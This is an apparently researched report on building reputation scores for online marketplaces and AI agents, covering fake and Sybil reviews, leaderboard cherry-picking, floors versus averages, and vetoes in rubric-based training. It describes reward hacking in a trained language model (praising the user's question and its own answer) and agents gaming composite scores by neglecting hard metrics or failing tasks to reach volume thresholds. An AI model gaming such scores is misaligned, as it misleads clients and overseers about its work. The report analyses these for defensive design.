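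These reviewers had ordered and paid for the product, so a rule that only paying customers may review wouldn't have stopped them. Such a rule makes false reviews more expensive, though, and evidence from hotels suggests that this helps. Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier's *Promotional Reviews* (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and on Expedia, where only customers who had booked through the site could. Small independent owners have more to gain from faking reviews than large chains do. The small owners' hotels had relatively more positive reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and the hotels next door to them had relatively more negative ones.

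The second result suggests that some owners were attacking their competitors, so a sudden run of bad reviews may come from a rival rather than from worse work. In both cases, a platform can compare reviews it can link to a paid job with reviews it can't. If the two groups differ a lot, it should examine the unlinked reviews first. Bought reviews like those on Amazon may still be present in both groups even if the groups agree.

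### What the law says

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule on consumer reviews in August 2024, effective that October. The rule prohibits fake reviews, payment for reviews that must express a particular opinion, some undisclosed reviews by company insiders, and certain ways of suppressing criticism. These prohibitions do not cover honest, unpaid reviews that a business requests only from satisfied customers.

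Selective requests can still be illegal under the older, more general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's endorsement guides, revised in 2023, explain how it interprets that ban. According to the guides, asking customers for private feedback and then inviting only the happy ones to post a public review may be unfair or deceptive if it makes the published reviews substantially more positive than they would otherwise be. The guides don't have the force of law, so the FTC would have to prove that the practice was unfair or deceptive.

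In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it thought might be violating the 2024 rule. It told them violations could cost up to $53,088 each. The letters were not findings that the companies had broken the law. They give little guidance on selective requests because they concerned the rule.

The consumer provisions of the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 took effect in April 2025. The Act bans fake reviews and reviews that conceal a payment or other incentive. It also bans publishing reviews misleadingly, such as by removing negative reviews while keeping positive ones. Anyone who publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

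The Act's list of banned review practices doesn't include asking only satisfied customers for reviews. An agent that does this doesn't remove negative reviews, because they were never written. A business that then advertised its 92 percent as the view of all its customers could break the Act's general rules against misleading consumers, depending on the facts. A platform that publishes reviews has a clearer duty to deal with fake reviews than with one-sided requests.

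### What Google's policy says

Google's policy for reviews on Google Maps is stricter than either law on this point. It prohibits businesses from discouraging negative reviews, selectively asking for positive ones, or offering incentives for reviews. Google can remove reviews that violate the policy and restrict a business's profile. These rules are conditions for using Google's service, so violating them isn't necessarily illegal. Any platform can adopt a similar rule, but enforcing it requires the request logs or surveys described above.

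### False reviews of AI agents

On the ERC-8004 standard's public registries for AI agents, reviewers don't have to be customers. An agent's owner and authorized operators can't rate it, but any other blockchain account can, and one person can open as many accounts as they like. Xiong and colleagues collected all registrations and feedback on three blockchains from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026, along with the files these records linked to and payment data.

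Xiong and colleagues identified Sybil reviewers by tracing who first funded their accounts. A new account needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, and the first account to send it any is its first funder. The researchers treated several reviewers as a coordinated group if one account was the first funder of them all, directly or through a chain of other accounts. They also linked reviewers across blockchains when the same address had funded them.

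| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

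The 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain is only 45 reviewers, but they wrote almost all the feedback there. One funder's 20 accounts produced 21,863 records about 312 agents, or 74 percent of all feedback records on that blockchain. Anyone who judged experience by the number of records would mostly have been counting this group's output.

The last row gives the median cost of raising an agent's average rating to 90 out of 100, which Xiong and colleagues calculated for ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale. The typical agent had so few ratings that one more rating of 100 was enough, so the cost is the transaction fee for a single rating. They find that the median agent on Base received 259 times that much in payments, though this was only 70 cents. Manipulation is extremely cheap, but the comparison doesn't show how much anyone earned from it, because the 70 cents covers all the payments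 an agent received, not the extra income from a better rating.

An attacker can also distort an agent's score with a single extreme rating, because the contract accepts numbers far outside the range from 0 to 100 and calculates a plain average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. More honest reviews offer little protection, because the attacker can enter a more extreme number. Limiting ratings to a fixed range prevents this attack, but it doesn't prevent a series of false 100s.

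### How far to trust the Sybil figures

Two reviewers can share a first funder without belonging to the same party. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, so an exchange that pays customers from an ordinary account would be the first funder of thousands of strangers. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but not exchanges that use ordinary accounts. They also report no test of the method on reviewers known to be independent or false, so its error rate is unknown.

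Excluding smart contracts causes errors in the other direction. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards. This looks like the work of a script, but the first-funder rule doesn't count such accounts. An operator could also avoid detection by funding each account from a different source. The true share of Sybil reviewers could therefore be higher or lower than the figures in the table.

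Even when one party controls the accounts, it isn't always trying to inflate scores. Among agents that still had some feedback after the removal, scores on Ethereum fell by a median of 11 points, as expected if the false reviews had been favorable, but they rose by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and by 0.2 on Base. The group with 20 accounts on BNB Smart Chain gave a rating of 70 in 73 percent of its records, which seems unlikely to have been meant to promote an agent. Some of these accounts may belong to automated monitoring services or to people testing the system.

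The groups' behavior supports the overall conclusion better than the funding data alone does. Many groups gave long lists of agents the same few scores and labels, and one account on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Whatever their purpose, those ratings don't represent 1,181 clients or even 1,181 jobs. A platform should count distinct clients with a real transaction and include each client's opinion only once.

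Proof of payment would help only if someone checks it. ERC-8004 has an optional field for it, but the contract doesn't verify the contents. Fewer than 1 percent of the records on any of the three blockchains included such proof. On Base, 92.6 percent of the records with proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records without any evidence. Even if the registry verified payments, an operator could pay its own agent from a second account and, as the agent's owner, get back everything but the fees, much as Amazon sellers refund their reviewers.

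An early draft of the standard from Ethereum required a client to get a signed authorization from the agent before leaving feedback. This would have kept out strangers who wanted to damage an agent's score, but it would also have let the agent choose who could review it, making selective solicitation easy. Agents were supposed to sign when they accepted a task, before they could know whether the client would be satisfied, but an agent could refuse to sign or set the authorization to expire early. According to the draft, Sybil attacks would also remain possible, since an agent can authorize its own false clients. A platform avoids both problems if it issues the authorization itself after every paid job.

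### Publishing only the best score

Developers of AI models can select which scores to publish, as well as select reviewers. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now run by LMArena, shows people two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a rating like those used in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the leaderboard let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has competing models on the leaderboard.

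Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names to show that luck affects the scores. The copies' scores differed by 17 points. A company that can submit many copies and keep the best score will make its model look better than it is. In a simulation, they estimated that choosing the best of ten versions could raise the published score by around 100 points.

LMArena replied that the simulation was misleading and that the real advantage was much smaller, about 11 points for a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. It also argued that the effect of early luck fades because a model keeps collecting votes after its release. In its view, private tests help companies find out which version people prefer, and publishing that version improves the product.

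A short calculation shows why the estimates differ so much. If all versions are equally good and their scores vary only by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 10 will score 8 points too high on average, the best of 27 will score 10 points too high, and the best of 50 about 11. For the best of 10 to gain 100 points, the standard deviation would have to be 65 points. Luck would produce far less variation than that after thousands of votes, so a gain that large requires versions that voters like to different degrees. LMArena is therefore probably right that luck alone adds little when each version gets many votes.

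But voters' preferences are not the same as quality, for the reasons given earlier about models trained on user approval. A company with 27 attempts can find the version that appeals most to these voters, and new votes from the same kind of people won't correct that. The published score may also belong to a model that the public can't use. Meta advertised the score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but the version it released ranked far lower. LMArena later said that Meta's interpretation of its policy had not matched what it expected from companies, and it changed the policy.

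Luck matters more on a reputation platform, where agents have far fewer ratings. Suppose a developer registers 20 identical agents, each of which satisfies 70 percent of its clients. After 10 honest reviews each, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one has 9 or more positive reviews, and a 44 percent chance that at least one has a perfect record. The developer can then advertise the agent with the best record and abandon the rest. A platform can prevent this by combining the reviews of all agents from the same developer that run the same software, or by counting only the reviews an agent receives after the developer has chosen it.

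## Combining several metrics so that one cannot make up for another

Even when a platform trusts each of its metrics, an agent can exploit the way it combines them into one score. Under the usual formula, the agent can neglect the metric that takes the most effort and make up the loss on another.

Four formulas cover most of the options. In each, m₁, m₂ and m₃ are metrics that range from 0 to 100, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1.

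- *Weighted average*: w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃
- *Geometric mean*: m₁^w₁ × m₂^w₂ × m₃^w₃, which with equal weights is the cube root of m₁ × m₂ × m₃
- *Minimum*: the lowest of m₁, m₂ and m₃
- *Average subject to floors*: the weighted average if every metric reaches its floor, and 0 otherwise

The rules differ in how far a strong metric can make up for a weak one. Suppose one agent scores 100, 100 and 10, and a rival scores 45 on everything. With equal weights, the first agent has an average of 70 and a geometric mean of 46, so it beats the rival under both rules. It loses under the minimum rule, where it scores 10, and with floors of 30 on each metric, where it scores 0. The geometric mean is therefore still compensatory, although a zero on any metric makes the whole score zero. It depends on ratios, so doubling one metric from 10 to 20 raises the score by the same percentage as doubling another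 from 50 to 100.

How a platform scales each metric can also affect the ranking. For example, it has to convert a response time in minutes into a score out of 100. If it gives full marks for a reply within an hour instead of a minute, the ranking may change under both the average and the minimum. The geometric mean is less sensitive, because multiplying every agent's speed score by the same number doesn't change the ranking. A platform can set each floor in the metric's own units, such as four hours or 80 percent, but it still needs a common scale for the average.

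### One agent under four rules

In a hypothetical example, an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between speed, completion and accuracy. Each unit spent on speed adds 20 points to that metric, while each unit spent on completion or accuracy adds 10. No metric can exceed 100. All three are measured correctly and have equal weight in the overall score, and the agent tries only to maximize that score.

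Under the average, the agent spends 5 units to bring speed to 100, then puts the other 5 into completion and ignores accuracy, for scores of (100, 50, 0). It could get the same average by splitting those last 5 units between completion and accuracy, so the rule doesn't force it to give up on accuracy. But it would do so if accuracy were even slightly harder to improve than completion.

Changing the weights doesn't solve this. With weights of 20, 40 and 40 percent, every unit of effort adds 4 points whichever metric it goes to, so the agent has no reason to prefer one division of effort over another. With 20, 39 and 41 percent, it puts all its effort into accuracy and ends up at (0, 0, 100).

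Under the geometric mean, the agent maximizes the product of the three metrics by dividing its effort equally, which gives (67, 33, 33). Under the minimum, it brings all three metrics to the same level by putting 2 units into speed and 4 into each of the others, which gives (40, 40, 40). With floors of 30, it needs 1.5 units for speed and 3 for each of the others. It then puts the remaining 2.5 units into speed and reaches (80, 30, 30).

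| Rule | Speed | Completion | Accuracy | Lowest metric | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 67 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 44 |
| Minimum | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average with floors of 30 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 46.7 |

The last two columns show what the work is worth to two clients. The first client needs all three qualities, as with a legal filing that has to be on time, complete and correct, so the work is worth only as much as its lowest metric. Scoring by the average produces no value for this client, and scoring by the minimum produces the most. The second client cares only about the average, perhaps because it wants rough drafts quickly and has staff to correct them. For this client, floors of 30 reduce the value from 50 to 46.7, and scoring by the minimum reduces it to 40.

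Floors up to 25 don't lower the second client's average, because the agent can reach (100, 25, 25) with its 10 units, which still averages 50. Above 25, raising all the floors by one point takes 0.2 units of effort away from speed. Speed falls by 4 points while completion and accuracy gain 1 each, so the average drops by two thirds of a point. Floors of 40 produce the same result as the minimum.

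Many clients are somewhere in between. If a client's value is the geometric mean of the three metrics, the four rules give it 0, 42.0, 40.0 and 41.6. For this client, floors of 30 do almost as well as the rule that exactly matches its preferences.

Floors of 45 would take 11.25 units, more than the agent has. Every choice then scores 0, so the agent has no reason to make any effort. The platform could instead rank agents that miss a floor below all the agents that meet the floors, and this agent's choice would then depend on how the platform ordered that lower group. The agent would go back to (100, 50, 0) if the platform used the ordinary average, and would choose (40, 40, 40) if it used each agent's lowest metric.

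Another disadvantage of the minimum is that it magnifies measurement error. If an agent's true level is 60 on all three metrics and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of the three will be about 56 on average. With a standard deviation of 10, it will be about 52. A newcomer's metrics are based on fewer jobs and so contain more error, so the newcomer will tend to score lower than an established agent that is no better.

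### When an average works well

The average fails in this example because the tenth unit of effort on a metric adds as many points as the first, up to the limit of 100. The agent therefore works only on the metric that is easiest to raise until that metric reaches 100.

In much real work, each improvement takes more effort than the last. Suppose a score of m takes m²/1280 units of effort on speed and m²/640 on completion or accuracy. Speed still takes the least effort for a given score, but the first 10 points of accuracy take only 0.16 units, while going from 90 to 100 takes 3. An agent that maximizes the average now chooses (80, 40, 40), where one more point on any metric takes an eighth of a unit. The client that needs all three gets 40, compared with about 51 when the agent is scored by its lowest metric. Floors of 30 would change nothing, because the agent already exceeds them. Rising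 effort is also why a plain sum reached 98 percent of the ideal gain in the earlier example based on Baker's model.

An average can still allow severe neglect of a metric that takes much more effort than the others. If accuracy took ten times as much effort as before, the agent would let it fall to 4.5 and raise speed to 91. A designer therefore needs to know how quickly effort grows on each metric, and how the metrics compare. An automated agent may be able to reply instantly with almost no effort but need more computing time or better software for every gain in accuracy, which makes an average risky. Records can help the designer identify such cases, because agents that have reached the top of one metric while staying near the bottom of another probably face effort requirements like those in the first example.

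### Rewarding success on several tasks together

MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, analyze the conflict between an agent that would rather concentrate on one task and a principal who needs several. In their model, the tasks are *substitutes* for the agent, because they compete for its effort, but *complements* for the principal, because success on one is worth more if the other succeeds too. They find that the best pay scheme has to make the agent treat the tasks as complements too, by giving large rewards only for success on several tasks.

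In a hypothetical case, a client needs an agent to produce a program and its documentation, and either is useless without the other. If the agent concentrates on the program, it succeeds at the program 95 percent of the time and at the documentation 15 percent. If it divides its time, it succeeds at each task 50 percent of the time. The outcomes are independent.

| | Concentrates on the program | Divides its time |
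| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that both succeed | 14% | 25% |
| Chance that exactly one succeeds | 82% | 50% |
| Chance that neither succeeds | 4% | 25% |
| Expected pay at 10 per success | 11 | 10 |
| Expected pay at 40 for both and 0 otherwise | 5.7 | 10 |

An agent paid for each success has an incentive to concentrate on the program. Paying only for joint success gives it an incentive to divide its time instead, which raises the client's chance of a usable result from 14 to 25 percent. An agent that divides its time expects the same pay under both schemes.

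MacDonald and Marx also find that the best scheme is typically *nonmonotone*, that is, better results don't always bring more pay. The table suggests one possible reason. An agent that divides its time between the tasks is more likely to fail at both than one that concentrates on a single task, and exactly one success is a sign of concentrating. A contract designed to discourage concentration might therefore pay less for one success than for none. A reputation platform could hardly do the same, because an agent with one success could raise its score by deliberately spoiling the task it had done well.

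An average subject to floors shares the main feature of this scheme, which is that a high score requires adequate results on every metric. But it never falls when a metric rises, so it can't reproduce a nonmonotone scheme. The result also gives no reason to prefer floors to the minimum of the metrics, which also rewards joint success. And it depends on the client needing the tasks together, so it doesn't apply to the client that cares only about the average, for which the tasks aren't complements.

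### Why one score can't protect every metric

In *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024) show that, in general, no choice of weights prevents an agent from raising its score while one of its metrics gets worse. Their examples come from US hospitals, which Medicare's administrators and the magazine US News rate on many metrics. They look for the smallest set of published scores, each a weighted sum of the metrics, such that no metric can get worse unless at least one score falls.

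The number of scores the agency needs to publish depends on how the metrics move together. If deaths from pneumonia and from COVID-19 always rise and fall together, the agency can publish either one and protect both. If a hospital can reduce pneumonia deaths only by using too many antibiotics, the agency has to publish both pneumonia deaths and antibiotic use. When every metric can vary freely, the agency needs as many scores as metrics.

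Negative weights can reduce the number of scores needed. In one of Kabra and colleagues' examples, four related metrics need four scores if improving the metrics must never lower a score. Three scores are enough without that condition, but a hospital could then improve on every metric and see one of its scores fall.

Their theorems about the number of scores cover only weighted sums, so they don't address floors. The negative result also holds for any single score, however the platform calculates it, as (80, 30, 30) and (40, 40, 40) from the earlier example show. If the first ranks higher, an agent can raise its score by gaining 40 points in speed while completion and accuracy fall by 10 each. If the second ranks higher, an agent can raise its score by letting speed fall by 40 while the other two rise by 10 each. If they tie, an agent can move either way without lowering its score.

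Floors therefore guarantee only that an agent with a high score hasn't let any metric fall below its floor, not that every metric improves. Neither Kabra and colleagues nor MacDonald and Marx establish how much that weaker guarantee is worth to clients.

Kabra and colleagues also consider a less demanding goal, which is that the highest-scoring combination of metrics available to the agent should be *Pareto-optimal*. A combination is Pareto-optimal if the agent can't improve one metric without making another worse. Any average with positive weights meets this goal. But (100, 50, 0) is also Pareto-optimal, because the agent has used all its effort and can't gain accuracy without losing speed or completion. The goal therefore rules out wasted effort but doesn't prevent the agent from neglecting a metric.

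The minimum can fail even this test. Suppose the agent can't get accuracy above 20. It needs only 5 of its 10 units to bring all three metrics to 20, and more speed or completion wouldn't raise its score. The average, by contrast, rises whenever any metric improves.

A reputation system can publish the separate metrics next to the combined score. The Cairn platform keeps ratings on seven dimensions and lets a client's agent rank the options by any of them, but Chard and colleagues describe no minimum for any dimension.

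Their field data show how a combined score can hide a weakness. They had a language model rate comments by 5,000 AI agents on Moltbook, a social platform for such agents. The agents with the lowest overall ratings, below 0.35 out of 1, still scored 0.73 for good faith and 0.61 for staying on topic, but only 0.23 for reasoning. An equal-weight average of those three scores would be 0.52, which looks mediocre rather than bad. Separate scores make the weakness visible, but a platform that assigns work automatically still needs a rule for combining them.

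### A proposed score with minimums in the wrong places

*SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) proposes a way to score AI agents in online marketplaces. Ben Stone of SwarmSync.AI submitted it as an individual Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF treats such drafts as work in progress, and its page for the March 2026 version lists no publication stream or consensus, though Stone calls the proposal an open standard. A second version, from September 2026, changes how marketplaces sign the scores but not the formula or the tiers.

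The score uses an agent's last 90 days of browser tasks and payment transactions. Apart from rounding, it is

score = 400 × b × min(1, B/100) + 600 × p × min(1, P/50)

where B is the number of browser tasks and b the share that succeeded, and P is the number of transactions and p the share that settled successfully. The maximum is 1,000. The top tier, called ELITE, requires a score of at least 850, at least 100 browser tasks and at least 50 transactions.

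An agent that succeeds at 63 of 100 browser tasks and settles 50 of 50 payments scores 252 + 600 = 852 and qualifies for the top tier. An agent that succeeds 84 percent of the time at both scores 840 and does not qualify. An agent that succeeds at all 100 browser tasks but settles only 38 of 50 payments also qualifies, with 400 + 456 = 856.

The proposal's minimums apply only to the amount of work and the total score, so an agent can meet all of them with a poor success rate in either browser tasks or payments. A minimum on each success rate would prevent this. If it were 80 percent, for instance, the agent with 63 successful browser tasks would not reach the top tier, however reliable its payments were.

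The volume requirement also lets an agent reach the top tier by failing tasks. Up to 100 browser tasks, b × B/100 is the number of successes divided by 100, so failures don't lower the score. An agent that has done 63 browser tasks, all successfully, and settled all 50 of its payments also scores 852, but it has done too few tasks for the top tier. If it takes on 37 more and fails every one, its score stays at 852 and it gets promoted.

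Under Stone's proposal, the score also affects when an agent gets paid. If an agent scores 852, a marketplace would hold back about 32 percent of its payment until delivery. On a $1,000 job, this agent would have about $682 available immediately, even though it fails more than a third of its browser tasks.

Stone lists picking easy tasks as one of the known ways to manipulate the score. He refers readers to a section for a full treatment, but that section contains only a note about internet registries.

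*SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026), an extension to the proposal, adds a true minimum on one metric, safety. It tests agents with prompts designed to provoke harmful behavior and requires a safety score of at least 80 out of 100 for the top tier. It still has no minimum on either success rate, and adding more metrics to the sum makes each one easier to neglect. Browser tasks now count for 300 of 1,000 points, payments for 300, and the complexity of the work, safety and proof of identity for the remaining 400. An agent with full marks on everything else needs only 150 points from browser tasks to reach 850, so it can fail half of them.

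Even with the safety floor, an agent can make up for failing one safety test by passing others, because the safety score is itself a weighted average. A critical test, such as one where the agent could leak passwords, has a weight of 1.5, and a high-severity test has a weight of 1. If an agent fails one critical test and passes nine high-severity ones, it gets 9/10.5, or 85 out of 100, which is above the floor. If leaking passwords is unacceptable, the platform needs a separate rule for it.

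The calculation also needs checking. Stone works through an example with 12 tests and gets a safety score of 75, but by the formula in the same document, the score should be 89. The formula divides by the total weight of the tests, which is 10.1, while the example divides by the number of tests. The agent in the example meets the floor with a score of 89 but not with 75.

### Vetoes in the training of language models

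Developers who train a language model on several criteria also have to combine them. In rubric-based training, a *rubric* lists the criteria for a good response. Another model or a program checks each response against it, and training reinforces the responses with the highest combined reward.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a model called Rubicon this way, with more than 10,000 rubrics. They regard a weighted sum as a natural starting point, but add other mechanisms. One is a *veto*, which cancels the reward from all other criteria if a response fails a critical one. Another is *saturation*, which makes further gains on a criterion count for less once its score passes a threshold.

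Saturation alone would improve the result in the earlier example. Suppose the platform takes an average but counts only a quarter of each point above 50. Speed reaches 50 after 2.5 units, and another unit spent on it adds only 5 counted points. The agent then turns to completion and accuracy, where a unit still adds 10. It might bring completion to 50 and accuracy to 25, or both to 37.5. Accuracy is at least 25 either way, compared with 0 under the plain average. But an agent that finds accuracy very hard could still neglect it, which a floor would prevent.

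Huang and colleagues added the veto to Rubicon after reward hacking appeared early in training. They looked for recurring patterns in responses with suspiciously high rewards, then built a filter for two of them: opening with praise for the user's question, and praising the response itself. A response that did either got a reward of zero, whatever its other merits.

They report that the filter made training more stable and let them train for longer by reducing the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless. The finished model averaged 70.5 over seven tests of writing, emotional understanding and instruction-following, up from 65.3. But they report no experiment that isolates the effect of the veto or saturation. The improvement could come from the rubrics, the choice of training data or the order of training, so it isn't evidence that a veto works better than a weighted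 sum.

Huang and colleagues ran a comparison that supports the assumption behind MacDonald and Marx's model. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered the trained model's scores on two tests of instruction-following by about 6 points each. Training only on instruction-following lowered its score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. The tasks competed, at least in the model they trained. They dealt with this by training in stages, starting with instructions, rather than by changing how they combined the scores.

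Other developers use similar rules. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the results of checks for known forms of cheating. Each result is 0 or 1, so failing any check makes the reward zero. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a response earns partial credit for each criterion it meets and for a correct final answer, but loses both kinds of credit if it makes any of the listed mistakes. Both rules amount to an average with minimums, but use pass-or-fail tests instead of minimum scores.

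Labeling a criterion essential isn't enough to make it a veto. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response, but they also give every criterion a weight. If a developer simply added up the weights of the criteria a response met, a response that missed an essential one could still earn most of the reward. For the omission to invalidate the response, the formula has to cancel that reward.

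Vetoes also make errors in the checks more harmful. If ten independent checks each wrongly reject 5 percent of good responses, about 40 percent of good responses get no reward. In a weighted sum, each of those errors would remove only part of the reward. Vetoes are therefore best for a few serious failures that the checker can detect reliably.

A criterion is also useless for training if every response fails it or every response passes it. In the training method that *RuACT* (2026) examines, a model writes several responses to the same question and learns from the differences between their rewards. A criterion that adds the same amount to every reward doesn't change those differences, whatever its weight. *RuACT* reports that when a small model trained on medical questions, every response failed the criterion in 25 percent of the pairs of question and criterion, and every response passed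 in 36 percent. The model could learn only from the other 39 percent.

When every response fails one criterion in a weighted sum, that criterion lowers every reward equally, and the model can still learn from the others. If the criterion is a veto, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The agent facing floors of 45 was in the same position, since none of its choices earned any score.

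*RuACT* tested some of these requirements, which the model had rarely met, by stating them in the prompt. The share of responses that met them rose from 1 to 91 percent without any further training, so the model had mostly been able to meet them already. If nearly all agents on a platform miss a minimum, the platform should first check whether the agents or their developers know about it.

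## Setting the floor for each metric

A designer has to decide which metrics need a floor, how high to set each one, how many jobs an agent must do before a floor applies, and what an agent loses by missing it.

A metric needs a floor if clients would turn down an agent that does badly on it, however good the agent is at everything else. A client who orders a program gets nothing from fast, friendly replies if the program doesn't run, so completion needs a floor. The client might accept slow replies in exchange for better work, so response time can count toward the average without a floor. A platform can test this by asking clients to choose between pairs of agents, one of which is excellent on all but one metric. If nearly all clients refuse that agent once the metric drops below some level, the floor should be near that level.

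A failure that is unacceptable even once, such as leaking a password, calls for a veto rather than a minimum success rate. A minimum review count mostly screens out newcomers rather than bad agents.

The cost of a failure gives a more exact floor. For example, if a successful job gains the client $50 and a failed one costs the client $450, an agent with success rate p is worth 50p − 450(1 − p) dollars per job on average. This is zero at p = 0.9. Clients lose money on average by hiring an agent with a success rate below 90 percent, so the floor should be at least that high.

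The designer then has to check whether competent agents can meet the floor. Randomly assigned jobs give the best evidence. If competent agents succeed at 93 percent of such jobs, a floor of 90 percent is feasible. If they succeed at only 85 percent, hardly any agent will stay above the floor for long. Lowering it to 85 percent would keep the market open, but clients would lose an average of $25 per job. The platform would do better to offer only the kinds of job at which agents can reach 90 percent.

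### How often chance fails a good agent

Suppose the platform applies the 90 percent floor to an agent's last 30 jobs. The agent needs 27 successes, so it can fail at most three. If its true success rate is 93 percent and the jobs are independent, the chance of exactly k failures is

C(30, k) × 0.07^k × 0.93^(30 − k)

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k jobs out of 30. This gives about 11 percent for no failures, 26 percent for one, 28 percent for two and 20 percent for three. The unrounded figures add up to 84.5 percent, so the agent misses the floor about 15 percent of the time even though it is good enough.

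With three such floors on independent metrics, the agent meets all of them with probability 0.845³, or 60 percent, so it misses at least one about 40 percent of the time. If the same bad jobs caused the failures on all three metrics, the chance of missing at least one would be closer to 15 percent.

Repeated checks increase the risk that an agent will miss a floor. An agent checked against a single floor on four separate sets of 30 jobs has a 49 percent chance of missing it at least once.

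A designer also has to consider the opposite error. An agent with a true rate of 85 percent, which costs clients money, gets 27 or more successes out of 30 about 32 percent of the time. The following table compares several rules on both errors:

| Successes needed for each floor | 93% agent misses one floor | 93% agent misses at least one of three | 85% agent meets one floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
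| 27 of 30 | 15% | 40% | 32% |
| 90 of 100 | 9% | 25% | 10% |
| 270 of 300 | 2% | 6% | under 1% |
| 24 of 30 | 0.4% | 1% | 85% |
| 30 of 30 | 89% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 27 of 30, with a second set of 30 after a miss | 2% | 7% | 54% |

Only larger samples reduce both errors, but they also make newcomers wait. An agent that does five jobs a week needs six weeks to reach 30 jobs and more than a year to reach 300. An average over more jobs also changes more slowly when an agent gets worse. If the agent's success rate drops from 93 to 70 percent, its average over the last 30 jobs falls below 90 percent after about four more jobs, while its average over the last 300 takes about 40.

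The rules of 24 and 30 successes come from confidence bounds. Under the 24-success rule, the platform fails an agent only if an agent with a true success rate of exactly 90 percent would do that badly less than 5 percent of the time. Over 30 jobs, that means seven or more failures. The required success rate rises with the number of jobs, from 80 percent over 30 jobs to 87 percent over 300.

The second rule shifts the burden of proof to the agent. An agent passes only if its record is so good that an agent exactly at 90 percent would do as well less than 5 percent of the time. Over 30 jobs, that requires a perfect record, and with fewer than 29 jobs, even a perfect record isn't enough. The rule makes sense where a bad agent could injure someone, but on an ordinary platform it would reject nearly every competent agent with a short record.

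### Second chances and small samples

A grace period helps an unlucky agent only if the new results count enough to raise its score back above the minimum. On Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, sellers who fall below the minimums for their level have 30 days to recover, according to Fiverr's *Achieving levels*. One minimum applies to the average client rating over two years. If that minimum is 4.6, a freelancer with 100 ratings averaging 4.55 would need 13 five-star ratings in a row to get back above it, which may be impossible in a month. A grace period based on a number of new jobs, judged separately from the old ones, would work more like the last row of the table.

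Limits on rare failures are especially sensitive to sample size. The home-rental site Airbnb gives a Superhost badge to hosts who, among other things, cancel less than 1 percent of their bookings. According to Airbnb's *Superhost* page, a host with fewer than 100 reservations a year therefore can't cancel any. A host with a true cancellation rate of 0.5 percent would fail this requirement 39 percent of the time with 99 reservations. With 101 reservations, one cancellation is allowed, and the risk of failing drops to 9 percent. A host with only 10 reservations and a true rate of 2 percent, twice the limit, would pass 82 percent of the time.

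eBay handles small sellers differently, by pairing rates with counts. eBay's *Seller Center* lists a defect rate of at most 0.5 percent for Top Rated Sellers, "with three or fewer defects from unique buyers". Taken literally, this would disqualify a seller with four defects in 10,000 sales, so the count is more likely an allowance for small sellers. In an example for its lower standard, eBay faults a seller with three unresolved complaints in 100 sales for exceeding both a count of two and a rate of 0.3 percent.

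An allowance of three defects nearly eliminates failures caused by bad luck. Over 100 sales, a seller with a true defect rate of 0.4 percent would exceed a 0.5 percent limit 33 percent of the time without the allowance, but would almost never have four defects. The allowance also protects much worse sellers. A seller with a true defect rate of 2 percent, four times the limit, would have three or fewer defects 86 percent of the time.

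eBay also adjusts the period it examines. It judges the seller with 100 sales on the past 12 months, and a busier one on the past three. Other platforms could do the same to get enough evidence on occasional agents without judging busy ones on old work.

The platform still needs a rule for agents that haven't reached the minimum sample. If it gives them no work, it collects no more data on them, as in the Cairn simulation. If it treats them as having passed, a failed agent can return under a new name. A reasonable compromise is to give newcomers a separate label and small jobs, where a failure does little harm. Some clients then take on the risk of testing agents, so the platform may have to offer them a discount or a refund.

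### Exclude, cap or deduct

An agent that falls below a floor can be excluded from work, be denied a badge, have its score capped, or lose a fixed number of points. The minimums for Superhosts come from Airbnb's *How to become a Superhost* (2025). In the summer of 2026, two vendor guides, Hostfully's *Airbnb Superhost in 2026* (2026) and Closo's *How to Get Top Rated Seller on eBay* (2026), listed the same main thresholds as Airbnb and eBay, respectively.

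| System | Minimums | Effect of missing one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airbnb Superhost | Rating of 4.8; 90% of new messages answered within 24 hours; under 1% cancellations; 10 stays in a year, or 100 nights over three stays | Excludes the host from the badge |
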